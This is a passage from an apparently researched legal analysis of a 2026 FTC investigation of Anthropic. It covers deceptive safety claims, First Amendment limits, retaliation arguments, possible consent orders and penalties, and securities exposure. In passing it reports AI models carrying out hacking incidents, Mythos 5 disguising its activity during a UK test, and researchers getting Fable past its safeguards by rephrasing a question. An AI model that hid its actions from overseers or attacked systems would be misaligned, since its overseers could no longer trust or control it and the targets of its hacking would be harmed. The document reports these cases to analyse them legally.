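Ferguson's two positions can be reconciled because they concern different situations. In the Rytr case he was defending a toolmaker whose customers might misuse its product, while in September he was talking about developers who run the tool themselves. Anthropic both made and used the models in its hacking tests, so it could not blame a customer, and the harm was no longer hypothetical. Rytr would still help Anthropic dispute the size of the injury, because the FTC would have to meet the standard of proof it set for itself.

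Rytr gives Anthropic much more protection when criminals misuse Claude. A model that writes software has obvious legitimate uses, and knowing that some customers will abuse it is different from knowing which ones. The FTC still pursues companies that help others commit fraud. In his March speech, Mufarrige cited a $5 million settlement in 2025 with Paddle, a payment company that the agency accused of facilitating deceptive tech-support schemes. Anthropic would be in a similar position if its records showed that it kept serving an account after staff had linked the account to fraud, though nothing public suggests that this happened.

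The current FTC also seems more comfortable with deception cases. In *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, DiResta (2026) reports that the agency has cut back cases about what AI products can do but still pursues false claims about them. DiResta also reports that on 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on accuracy in AI systems, apparently the one Trump had ordered the previous December. Under the draft, a company that distorts a model's outputs for an undisclosed purpose may be deceiving users, and a disclosure hidden in fine print does not cure this. The draft fits Fable's restriction on AI development work, which Anthropic disclosed only in the system card, better than it fits any of the hacking incidents.

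## Free speech and the charge of political targeting

The First Amendment bars the FTC from punishing Anthropic for its opinions about AI, but it does not protect misleading advertisements for Claude. The agency can therefore challenge a launch post, but it has little power to challenge Amodei's essays or testimony to Congress. A system card is a borderline case. Anthropic could also argue that the investigation is retaliation for its opinions. A federal judge has found that the Pentagon retaliated against the company, but the public evidence that the FTC did so is much weaker.

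### Advertising and opinion

Under the Supreme Court's 1980 decision in Central Hudson, the government may ban misleading commercial speech. To restrict truthful advertising for a lawful product, it needs a substantial interest and a rule that advances that interest without going much further than necessary. The First Amendment fully protects advocacy on public questions, so the government can very rarely punish it, even when it is exaggerated or mistaken.

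Companies often mix commercial speech with discussion of public issues. In Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products (1983), Youngs, a condom maker, wanted to mail pamphlets to the public. One of them discussed venereal disease for eight pages and named the company only at the bottom of the last page. The Supreme Court considered whether the pamphlets were advertisements, whether they referred to a particular product and whether the company had an economic motive. No single factor was enough, but together they strongly suggested commercial speech. The Court added that a statement need not meet all three. It also refused to give the pamphlets full protection merely because they dealt with an important public issue, since any seller could then shield a false claim by linking it to a public debate. Youngs still won because its pamphlets were not misleading and the government had no good reason to keep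 them out of the mail.

Kasky v. Nike, which the California Supreme Court decided in 2002, is the closest case on a company defending its own conduct. Nike had answered reports of abuse in its suppliers' Asian factories with press releases, letters to newspapers, and letters to university presidents and athletic directors. Marc Kasky, a California resident, sued under the state's consumer-protection laws, alleging that Nike had made false statements about pay and working conditions. The court ruled 4–3 that such statements could be commercial speech. It considered three things:

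- The speaker. Nike sold shoes and clothing.
- The audience. It included likely buyers, and reporters who would pass the message on to them.
- The content. Nike made factual claims about its own business in order to protect its sales.

The court treated Nike's views on policy, such as how far American companies should answer for foreign factories, as fully protected. The dissenters objected that Nike faced much more risk than its critics for getting facts wrong. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding it. Two justices wrote that Nike's speech probably deserved stronger protection. Nike then settled by giving $1.5 million to a group that monitors factories, so no court decided whether Nike's statements were false.

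Kasky binds California's state courts but not federal courts, and a federal court hearing an FTC case would start from Bolger. Kasky would matter more to Anthropic if California's attorney general sued the company, as he has sued OpenAI.

The FTC has its own precedent for treating an opinion piece as an advertisement. In 1985 the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds bought newspaper space for an essay, "Of Cigarettes and Science", disputing the evidence linking smoking to heart disease. An FTC judge dismissed the case against the company because he considered the essay an editorial. The commissioners reversed him in 1988, reasoning that a paid message to consumers about the health effects of the company's own product could be commercial speech. Reynolds later settled.

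### An essay, a launch post, a system card and testimony

In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay arguing for "bright red lines" against certain uses of AI in surveillance and weapons, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). The essay is advocacy on public questions, so the FTC could not punish Amodei for it even if his predictions proved badly wrong. His financial interest in Anthropic does not change this, since newspapers also publish opinions for profit. A factual claim about how well Claude's filters work would have less protection, especially if Anthropic's sales staff sent it to customers. Reynolds argued that its essay was an editorial, but it lost that argument partly because it had paid to put its views in front of smokers.

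The FTC could still use the essay as evidence in a challenge to Anthropic's advertising. Courts allow the government to use protected speech to prove what someone knew or intended, so investigators could quote Amodei's warnings to show that he knew of a danger when Anthropic advertised a product as safe.

A launch post meets all three Bolger factors because Anthropic publishes it to promote a named product that it sells. Remarks in the post about the public importance of safety do not protect a misleading claim elsewhere in it. If Anthropic used a launch post to call for a new law, that call would remain protected.

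The system card is the hardest of the four to classify. It names a product, and Anthropic has an economic motive for publishing it, but it reads like a research report. Since January 2026, California has also required large developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, which helps Anthropic argue that the card is a disclosure and not an advertisement. Under Kasky, the card might well count as commercial speech anyway, because reporters read it and pass its claims on to buyers.

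Anthropic could also rely on ONY v. Cornerstone (2013), a federal appeals court decision in New York about a journal article comparing treatments for premature babies. The court held that conclusions on a question scientists still dispute could not be false advertising if the article described its data and methods accurately. Whether one model is "more aligned" than another is arguably such a question. But the decision concerned a different statute and a peer-reviewed journal, and it would not protect a false test score.

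Testimony to Congress, such as Amodei's to a Senate subcommittee in 2023, has the strongest protection, because the First Amendment separately guarantees the right to petition the government. Lying to Congress can be a crime, but prosecutors enforce that law, not the FTC. Companies may also lobby for rules that would hurt their competitors. In Noerr (1961), the Supreme Court refused to apply antitrust law to railroads that had run a deceptive publicity campaign to win laws against truckers. Ferguson's complaint that AI companies want a regulatory "moat" is therefore mostly about conduct his agency cannot punish.

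### The case that Washington is singling out Anthropic

In its October prospectus, Anthropic warned that its public positions on AI regulation and safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also warned of selective enforcement, worse treatment in government contracts and visa problems for its staff. The prospectus did not name Trump, who had mocked Amodei as a "perfect little angel" in September. The listed disputes include the FTC inquiry, but Anthropic's best evidence of hostility comes from its dispute with the Pentagon.

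That dispute began as a contract negotiation. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, asked Anthropic to make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept, saying he would otherwise label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump called its leaders "Leftwing nut jobs" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March.

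The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic in violation of the First Amendment. She found that the government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The government had also retreated from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to models in use on national security systems. Its remaining reason was that it could not trust a company that criticised it through the press. Lin noted that Hegseth's threat to invoke the Defense Production Act implied that Claude was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

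The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the parallel designation 2–1 on 25 September. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude posed a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It also held that Hegseth had not exceeded his constitutional authority, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records. The two courts applied different statutes, but they also differed sharply on how much deference the government deserved.

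On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)). The case was still pending in November.

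The June export controls are weaker evidence of political targeting. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) cites media reports that traced the order to researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. The researchers had found that they could get Fable to provide information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and Amazon took the finding to the White House. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability normal for a model that writes secure code.

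If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, the government restricted one company for a capability its competitor's product also had. That would be unequal treatment, but not necessarily punishment for speech, since officials may have overreacted to a specific warning they had just received about Fable. Hegseth wrote in response that events kept proving the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out "forever". This makes the political explanation more plausible, although he does not run the Commerce Department or the FTC.

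### What a retaliation claim must prove

A company that accuses an agency of retaliation must prove that it engaged in protected speech, that the agency did something that would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again, and that the speech caused the agency to act. Causation is usually the hardest to prove. Courts presume that agencies act in good faith, and an agency can win despite a hostile motive if it shows that it would have taken the same step anyway.

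The D.C. Circuit's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025) is the best guide to how such a claim fares against an FTC demand. In November 2023 Media Matters, a left-leaning press monitor, reported that corporate advertisements on X, Elon Musk's social network, appeared beside antisemitic posts. In May 2025 the FTC sent the group a civil investigative demand for twenty categories of information, including its editorial methods and finances. The agency said it was investigating whether groups had colluded to organise advertising boycotts. Media Matters sued, and in August a district judge temporarily blocked the demand, finding that it was probably retaliatory.

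The recipient of an FTC demand normally cannot challenge it in court until the agency asks a court to enforce it. Media Matters could sue earlier because its staff had sworn that the demand was already damaging their work, for example by leading them to avoid reporting on the FTC. The Supreme Court has since strengthened the basis for such early lawsuits. In a unanimous 2026 decision, First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport, it recognised that subpoenas can harm First Amendment rights, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group.

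In October 2025 the D.C. Circuit refused, 2–1, to suspend the district judge's order. The majority relied on circumstantial evidence. Ferguson had campaigned for the chairmanship by promising to stand up to "the radical left", and he had hired three people who had publicly attacked Media Matters. The FTC also did not provide the legally required explanation of the suspected violation until after Media Matters sued. The judges doubted that the generic resolution the FTC had attached was enough. This matters for Anthropic because the FTC's rules treat a copy of the resolution as sufficient notice.

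Judge Walker dissented. He pointed out that the article did not mention the FTC, that it appeared a year and a half before the investigation, and that the agency had sent sixteen other demands in the same investigation. Even the majority said that Media Matters would face "daunting legal hurdles" at trial and described the facts as presumably unique.

On 16 April 2026 the FTC withdrew its demand to Media Matters, saying that a settlement with three advertising agencies had resolved the matter. It also dropped its demands to NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index, which both rate news sites, as Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026) reported. Media Matters dismissed its lawsuit before trial on 4 May, after the FTC agreed never to send it a "substantially similar" demand, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson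 targets news media as FTC chair* (2025), a page that its editors keep updating. Media Matters (2026) called this a "complete and total victory", but no court made a final finding that the FTC had retaliated.

### How Anthropic's position compares

| | Media Matters | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Protected speech | An article about advertisements on X | Essays, calls for regulation, and criticism of two military uses of AI |
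| Ferguson's remarks | Said the FTC must investigate because "progressives" fighting disinformation would not give up | Said AI companies frighten the public to win rules that suit them |
| Earlier government action | Demands from Texas and Missouri, both of which courts blocked | Two Pentagon designations, one of which a court found retaliatory, and export controls |
| FTC's explanation | None at first | Possible consumer-protection violations; the wording of the demand is not public |
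| Other recipients | Sixteen | OpenAI, with more expected |
| Evidence of silenced speech | Sworn statements from staff | None public |

Anthropic would have little trouble showing that it engaged in protected speech. But it might struggle to sue before the FTC tries to enforce the demand, because it would need evidence that the demand is already restricting what it says. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it expects to keep speaking out on AI policy and supporting political groups, which would make that harder to show.

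Ferguson's "moat" remark is probably his most useful public statement for Anthropic. Asking for regulations is protected petitioning, so a court could read the remark as hostility to speech. He made a version of it on Fox News on 20 September, ten days before the FTC confirmed the investigation, according to 杨's *美FTC被曝加大对Anthropic、OpenAI等AI巨头调查力度*, a Chinese account of the New York Post's story.

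It also has an innocent reading. An official in charge of competition policy has good reason to worry that large companies will use their own safety failures to justify rules that smaller ones cannot afford. Ferguson told senators in April, before the summer's incidents, that early, general regulation of AI would kill innovation, and he applied this view well beyond Anthropic. A senior FTC official also told the Post that the agency was not asking the companies to stop or change anything, and that existing law was sufficient.

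OpenAI's treatment is the main evidence against a claim that the FTC singled out Anthropic. OpenAI received the same kind of demand in an investigation that the FTC calls industry-wide, and state attorneys general have pursued OpenAI much harder than Anthropic. Curi reported that people at other companies also received testimony demands, so those demands do not clearly show special treatment either.

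Equal treatment does not completely rule out retaliation, since an agency could punish two companies for similar opinions. But Anthropic would still have to show that its speech caused the demand, and the FTC has an obvious alternative explanation. Both companies had disclosed hacks by their models by 14 October, so an agency with no interest in Amodei's opinions could have asked for the same records.

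Officials say that Ferguson's concerns preceded the Hugging Face attack. Records of a consumer-protection concern from that time would help show that the incidents were not a pretext. Without such records, the early start would help Anthropic, because the attack could not explain why the investigation began. The FTC could still argue that the later incidents would have led it to send the October demands anyway.

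On the public evidence, Anthropic's retaliation claim is weaker than the one Media Matters brought. The text of the demand could change that. Requests for launch posts and test records would fit a consumer-protection case, but requests for drafts of Amodei's essays or the company's correspondence with members of Congress would look much more like an attempt to punish advocacy.

### The FTC's independence from the White House

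Congress designed the FTC to have five commissioners, no more than three from one party, and allowed the president to remove them only for cause. In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without claiming cause. A Republican, Melissa Holyoak, later left for another federal job. By April 2026 only Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans, remained, according to *Senators Press FTC Members on Independence from Trump at Hearing* (Lima-Strong, 2026).

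On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in Trump v. Slaughter that the limit on removing FTC commissioners was unconstitutional. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it makes rules, decides cases and sues companies, so the president must be able to dismiss its commissioners. The decision overruled a 1935 precedent that also concerned an FTC commissioner. The three dissenters warned that it would unsettle more than a century of law and practice.

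Trump could therefore dismiss Ferguson for closing the Anthropic investigation, or for pursuing it too hard. A president's influence over the FTC is no longer improper in itself, and evidence of White House involvement would not by itself defeat the demand. But the First Amendment still applies to the president, and his hostile statements about Anthropic may now be more relevant to a retaliation claim because the people who run the investigation depend on him for their jobs.

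At the April hearing, Senator Andy Kim asked Ferguson whether White House officials had told him to take up or drop cases. Ferguson said they had not. He later said he had discussed policy questions before the FTC with White House advisers, and he declined to comment on any discussions with Trump. The agency says it opened this investigation in the summer, after Ferguson gave these answers, so they do not show whether the White House had any part in it.

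Ferguson also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force that called Anthropic's conduct on government websites "unauthorized and fraudulent". Hearing about incidents at several agencies can help him respond to them more quickly, but he could later have to vote on whether the company broke the law.

In 1970 the D.C. Circuit set aside an FTC order against the Cinderella finishing schools because the agency's chairman had given a speech that seemed to prejudge their case. The court asked whether a disinterested observer could conclude that he had made up his mind before hearing it. If the FTC brought a case before its own administrative judge, the commissioners would hear the appeal, and Anthropic could use that test to seek Ferguson's removal from the case. Its argument would be weaker than Cinderella's because the task force's statement was not Ferguson's alone and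 concerned incidents Anthropic had disclosed itself. If the FTC sued in federal court instead, an independent judge would decide the case and the objection would largely disappear.

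## What the FTC could order

If the FTC decided that Anthropic had violated Section 5, the most likely result would be a settlement with no fine. Anthropic would accept limits on what it can claim about safety, and would face large penalties only if it later broke them. Such an order would affect launch posts and system cards much more than Claude itself.

### Four ways the investigation could end

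The mildest outcome is for the FTC to close the case. Its closing letters usually state that closing a case does not mean that no violation occurred, so Anthropic could not honestly present closure as approval of its safety claims. State attorneys general could still sue over the same statements.

If Anthropic accepted a consent order, it would give up its right to appeal, according to the FTC's memo on its powers. The FTC's consent orders with Google in 2011 and Facebook in 2012 had 20-year terms, so a similar order about Fable could apply to models that haven't been designed yet.

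If Anthropic refused to settle, the FTC could file an administrative complaint and, if it won, order the company to stop the practice. Appeals can make this slow. In POM Wonderful's case, more than four years passed between the FTC's complaint and the appeals court's decision. An AI developer would probably replace every model named in the complaint in that time.

Under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, the agency can instead ask a federal judge for an injunction. It needs reason to believe that the company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, which could be an obstacle if Anthropic has already corrected the conduct. In 2019 the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of an FTC suit against the drug company Shire ViroPharma because the disputed conduct had ended about five years earlier. That ruling does not bind courts in California, but Anthropic could still cite it in a dispute over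 Fable's restriction on AI development work, since the company began notifying users after the launch.

### Why a first violation usually brings no fine

Section 5 does not let the FTC fine a company for a first violation. Law360's *FTC Requires Co. To Cease Inaccurate AI Detection Claims* makes this point about Workado, which accepted an order but paid no penalty.

For decades the FTC got round the limit by asking judges, under Section 13(b), to make companies repay their customers or surrender their profits. This was its main way of obtaining money for first violations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). The U.S. Supreme Court ended the practice in *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), holding unanimously that Section 13(b) does not authorise such payments. The case concerned Scott Tucker, whose companies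 made payday loans on misleading terms. A lower court had upheld an award of $1.27 billion, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2021).

The FTC can still seek refunds under Section 19. If a company breaks one of the agency's specific rules, the FTC can go straight to court. If it has broken only the general ban in Section 5, the FTC must first win an administrative order, wait for any appeals to end, and then prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Proof that a company had cut a qualification to hide a bad test result might meet that standard, but an honest disagreement about what "safe" means probably would not. To seek refunds over the June 2026 launch post by the administrative route, the FTC would have to start its administrative case within three years of the alleged deception.

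Some laws allow penalties for a first violation. National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026) lists several, including the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which covers online subscriptions and requires sellers to disclose all material terms before charging. In 2021 the FTC used that law against MoviePass, a cinema subscription service, accusing it of secretly making it harder for heavy users to see the films they had paid for. The FTC could try a similar argument about Fable's restriction, because some subscribers may have received a weaker product without knowing it. MoviePass settled, so the theory was not tested in that case.

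The FTC can also seek penalties from a company that knew the agency had ruled a practice illegal in a case against someone else. That earlier case must have ended in a contested decision, but Evolv, IntelliVision, DoNotPay and Workado all settled, so the agency would have to rely on older decisions about evidence for advertising claims. It did this in 2023, when it sent warning notices to about 670 companies that sell health products. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic has received such a notice.

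### How penalties grow once an order exists

A company that breaks a final FTC order can owe up to $53,088 for each violation, according to eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025). This maximum normally rises with inflation every January. It did not rise in 2026 because a government shutdown had left officials without the October 2025 price data they needed, according to Vought's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* (2026). The FTC has to ask a federal court to impose the penalty.

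The maximum penalty per violation matters much less than how the court counts violations. Under the FTC Act, each violation is a separate offence, and so is each day a company continues to disobey an order. Suppose an imaginary developer, Larkmere, is under an order and repeats its unsupported claim that its safeguards block 99% of hacking attempts. It keeps the launch post online for 90 days and emails the claim to 100,000 customers.

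| What counts as a violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The decision to make the claim | 1 | $53,088 |
| Each day the post is online | 90 | About $4.8 million |
| Each email | 100,000 | About $5.3 billion |

Doubling the maximum per violation would double each of these sums. Counting emails instead of days multiplies the penalty by more than 1,100.

Judges rarely impose penalties close to such totals. In 1981 a federal appeals court agreed that Reader's Digest had violated an FTC order almost 18 million times, once for each mailing that contained an imitation cheque or similar document. At the maximum of $10,000 each, the penalty could have reached about $179 billion. The court upheld $1.75 million, roughly ten cents a mailing. Judges consider a company's good faith, the harm it caused and its ability to pay, among other things.

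The penalty at the lowest count would be trivial for a company of Anthropic's size. Mowshowitz put its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or $53,088 about every 25 seconds. The penalty at the highest count in the example would equal nearly a third of that quarter's revenue. Facebook paid nothing when it accepted its 2012 order over privacy claims. In 2019, after the FTC accused it of breaking that order, Facebook agreed to the $5 billion civil penalty mentioned in the Congressional Research Service's *Unfair or Deceptive Acts or Practices (UDAP) Enforcement Authority*.

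### What an order on safety claims could contain

| Term | Model | What it would mostly change at a developer |
|---|---|---|
| No claims without evidence | Workado (2025) | Launch posts and system cards |
| Retained test records | Workado (2025) | How staff document tests and approve wording |
| Notice to customers | DoNotPay (2025) | What existing customers know |
| Outside assessments | GoDaddy (2025) | Safeguards, if the assessor finds weaknesses |
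| Deletion of models or data | Everalbum (2021) | The models |

The ban on unsupported claims would affect a launch post most directly. Workado's order, quoted by CyberScoop, requires the company to have evidence when it first makes a claim and "each time such representation is made thereafter". That requirement would be hard to meet for a developer that keeps retraining its filters. Anthropic replaced Fable's biology classifier within two months, so such an order would have barred it from continuing to advertise the June results as if they described the new version. Its lawyers would probably want fewer adjectives, and a date and version number beside every figure.

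Workado must also keep any documents about its testing protocol (Dori, 2025, *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations*). Storing such documents would cost an AI developer almost nothing. Deciding before a launch which test supports which claim would be harder, and many companies do it only after a complaint. The developer could then explain in a system card how the tests behind a claim worked and which results counted against it.

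The FTC could order Anthropic to notify its customers, which would cost little but be embarrassing. Workado had to email eligible customers about its settlement, according to the FTC. DoNotPay had to warn past subscribers about the limits of its legal features, which is closer to what a Claude user would need. A programmer who had given Claude unrestricted access to a work computer could act on a plain warning about reckless behaviour, but could do little with news of a settlement.

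The FTC could require outside assessments of the product itself. It accused GoDaddy, a web hosting company, of misleading customers about its security. The final order, issued in May 2025 under Chairman Ferguson, requires GoDaddy to run a proper security programme and have an independent assessor review it every two years. A similar order for an AI developer could require regular checks to confirm that its test environments are sealed and that someone reads the transcripts. The order would have to spell out those duties, because a court threw out the FTC's order against LabMD as too vague.

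However, assessors can miss the main problem. PricewaterhouseCoopers reviewed Facebook's privacy programme under the 2012 order and found it effective for a period ending in February 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that a researcher had passed users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, and this misuse later led to the $5 billion penalty. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report is more encouraging, but METR did that work voluntarily and no order defines its role.

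Deletion of data and models is the most severe term and the least likely in a case about safety claims. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but the FTC alleged that it kept them. The agency made the company delete the photos and the face recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. In 2023 the FTC ordered the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete images of shoppers and the models built from them, after accusing it of using face recognition that wrongly flagged people as shoplifters. Rite Aid also accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance.

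In both cases the FTC targeted models that the companies had built from people's images. An exaggerated claim about a hacking filter gives no similar reason to destroy a model. Breaking the promise "We won't use this data to train new Claude models" would give one, but the remedy could still be out of proportion. Developers have no reliable way to remove a few thousand conversations from a finished model, so Anthropic might have to retrain from an earlier version at enormous cost. Everalbum and Rite Aid settled, but Anthropic would have strong reason to fight such a demand in court. Both orders also predate Ferguson's chairmanship.

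### What Anthropic told investors about the cost

Anthropic's prospectus describes the FTC's demand as covering consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security, according to Almazora. That matches most of what an unnamed source told Axios. Almazora's summary does not mention marketing, although "consumer protection" is broad enough to include it.

Neither Almazora nor Curi gives a dollar figure for the significant costs that Anthropic warned of. Anthropic also warned that it might have to change the design of its models. A Workado-style order would not require that, and a senior FTC official has said that the agency was not asking companies to change anything. The warning would make more sense if the FTC pursued an unfairness case over weak safeguards or demanded deletion over a broken privacy promise.

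Indirect costs could exceed any payment to the FTC. Investigations take up executives' time, and business customers may hesitate to depend on a supplier in trouble with regulators. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported on 2 October that the company saw government actions and attitudes as a threat to its revenue and reputation. Almazora adds that Anthropic expects it may face claims for product liability, negligence and failure to warn. According to the prospectus, whether AI counts as a product or a service is still unsettled, which could affect how much the company would owe. Private plaintiffs could copy the allegations in an FTC complaint even if Anthropic had settled without admitting them.

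### Exposure to investors

Shareholders could also sue over the same safety statements. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, misstated a material fact or left out a material fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive. They can recover losses up to the offering price, except for losses the company shows had another cause. For statements outside the prospectus, such as a launch post, investors usually rely on the SEC's Rule 10b-5 and must prove the company knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about whether it was.

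Facebook's case shows that the same facts can violate both consumer-protection and securities law. On the day the FTC announced its $5 billion penalty in 2019, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, announced a separate $100 million settlement. The SEC said Facebook had told investors that someone might misuse its users' data when it already knew that someone had. Anthropic's prospectus avoids that mistake on at least one subject, because it states as fact that its safeguards "have been" circumvented.

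Its account of the hacking incidents may be more open to challenge. According to Almazora, Anthropic told investors it had found no evidence that the four models involved had tried to evade human oversight or coordinate with one another. Neither this statement nor the similar one in Anthropic's September post mentions the UK test, in which Mythos 5 disguised its activity. An investor could argue that the omission is misleading, unless the prospectus covers that test elsewhere.

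Investors and customers also care about different claims. Shareholders have more reason than subscribers to care how fast AI is accelerating Anthropic's own research, since Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying the core business plan depends on AI that improves itself. METR's finding that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration could therefore matter more in a securities case than in an FTC case. The understatement would still be an awkward basis for a securities case, because faster progress may have made the shares worth more.

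Anthropic's shareholders may be quicker to sue because they have few other ways to object. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that the company warned that voting shareholders may find it hard to replace directors and managers.

### Whether liability would make developers publish less

Much of the public evidence against Anthropic comes from the company itself. If the FTC built a case on Anthropic's incident reports, other developers could conclude that they should disclose less. The company's supporters make this argument, and its critics could too, because they rely on the same reports. But a developer that has to prove its claims might instead drop the vague ones and run better tests for the rest.

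The early history of privacy policies suggests that liability does not stop companies from publishing. In a 1998 FTC survey, only 14% of commercial websites disclosed anything about how they handled personal information. In a 2000 survey the share was 88%, even though the FTC had begun to sue companies that broke their privacy promises. But companies also hoped to persuade Congress that the privacy laws it was considering were unnecessary, and their policies often promised little. In the 2000 survey, only 20% of sites even partly met all four of the FTC's standards for notice, choice, access and security.

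Research on company forecasts suggests the opposite. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001) found that technology and drug companies issued more forecasts after Congress gave forecasts more protection from shareholder lawsuits in 1995. Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009) found that companies tended to disclose less after shareholders had sued them over their disclosures. A risk report is more like a forecast than a privacy policy, because its writer is trying to describe something uncertain and may be wrong in good faith.

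Aviation offers a way to encourage people to report mistakes. In 1975 the US aviation regulator invited pilots to report their own, but many feared that it would punish them. The next year NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, took over collecting the reports. It removes names before publishing them. Pilots and other aviation workers have since sent in well over a million reports. The method would work less well for AI, because only a handful of companies make the leading models and readers could easily guess which one had the accident.

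Developers cannot stop disclosing risks altogether, because California requires transparency reports for new frontier models and securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to describe material risks. Chakravorti's proposed second prospectus, written for the public, would extend that duty to risks that investors do not bear. But mandatory reports can contain little detail, and the most useful parts of Anthropic's disclosures, such as its reruns of the hacking incidents, went beyond what any of these laws clearly required.

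The effect on developers would depend on which statements the FTC challenged. Challenging "made safe for general use" would make them more careful in advertisements, but challenging the July incident report, which Anthropic corrected in September, would lead them to publish such reports later or not at all. California's law on frontier models forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those that a developer made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Section 5 has no such exemption. Congress has protected internet providers and some other companies that voluntarily report suspected fraud to the FTC, but not AI developers that report their own failures.
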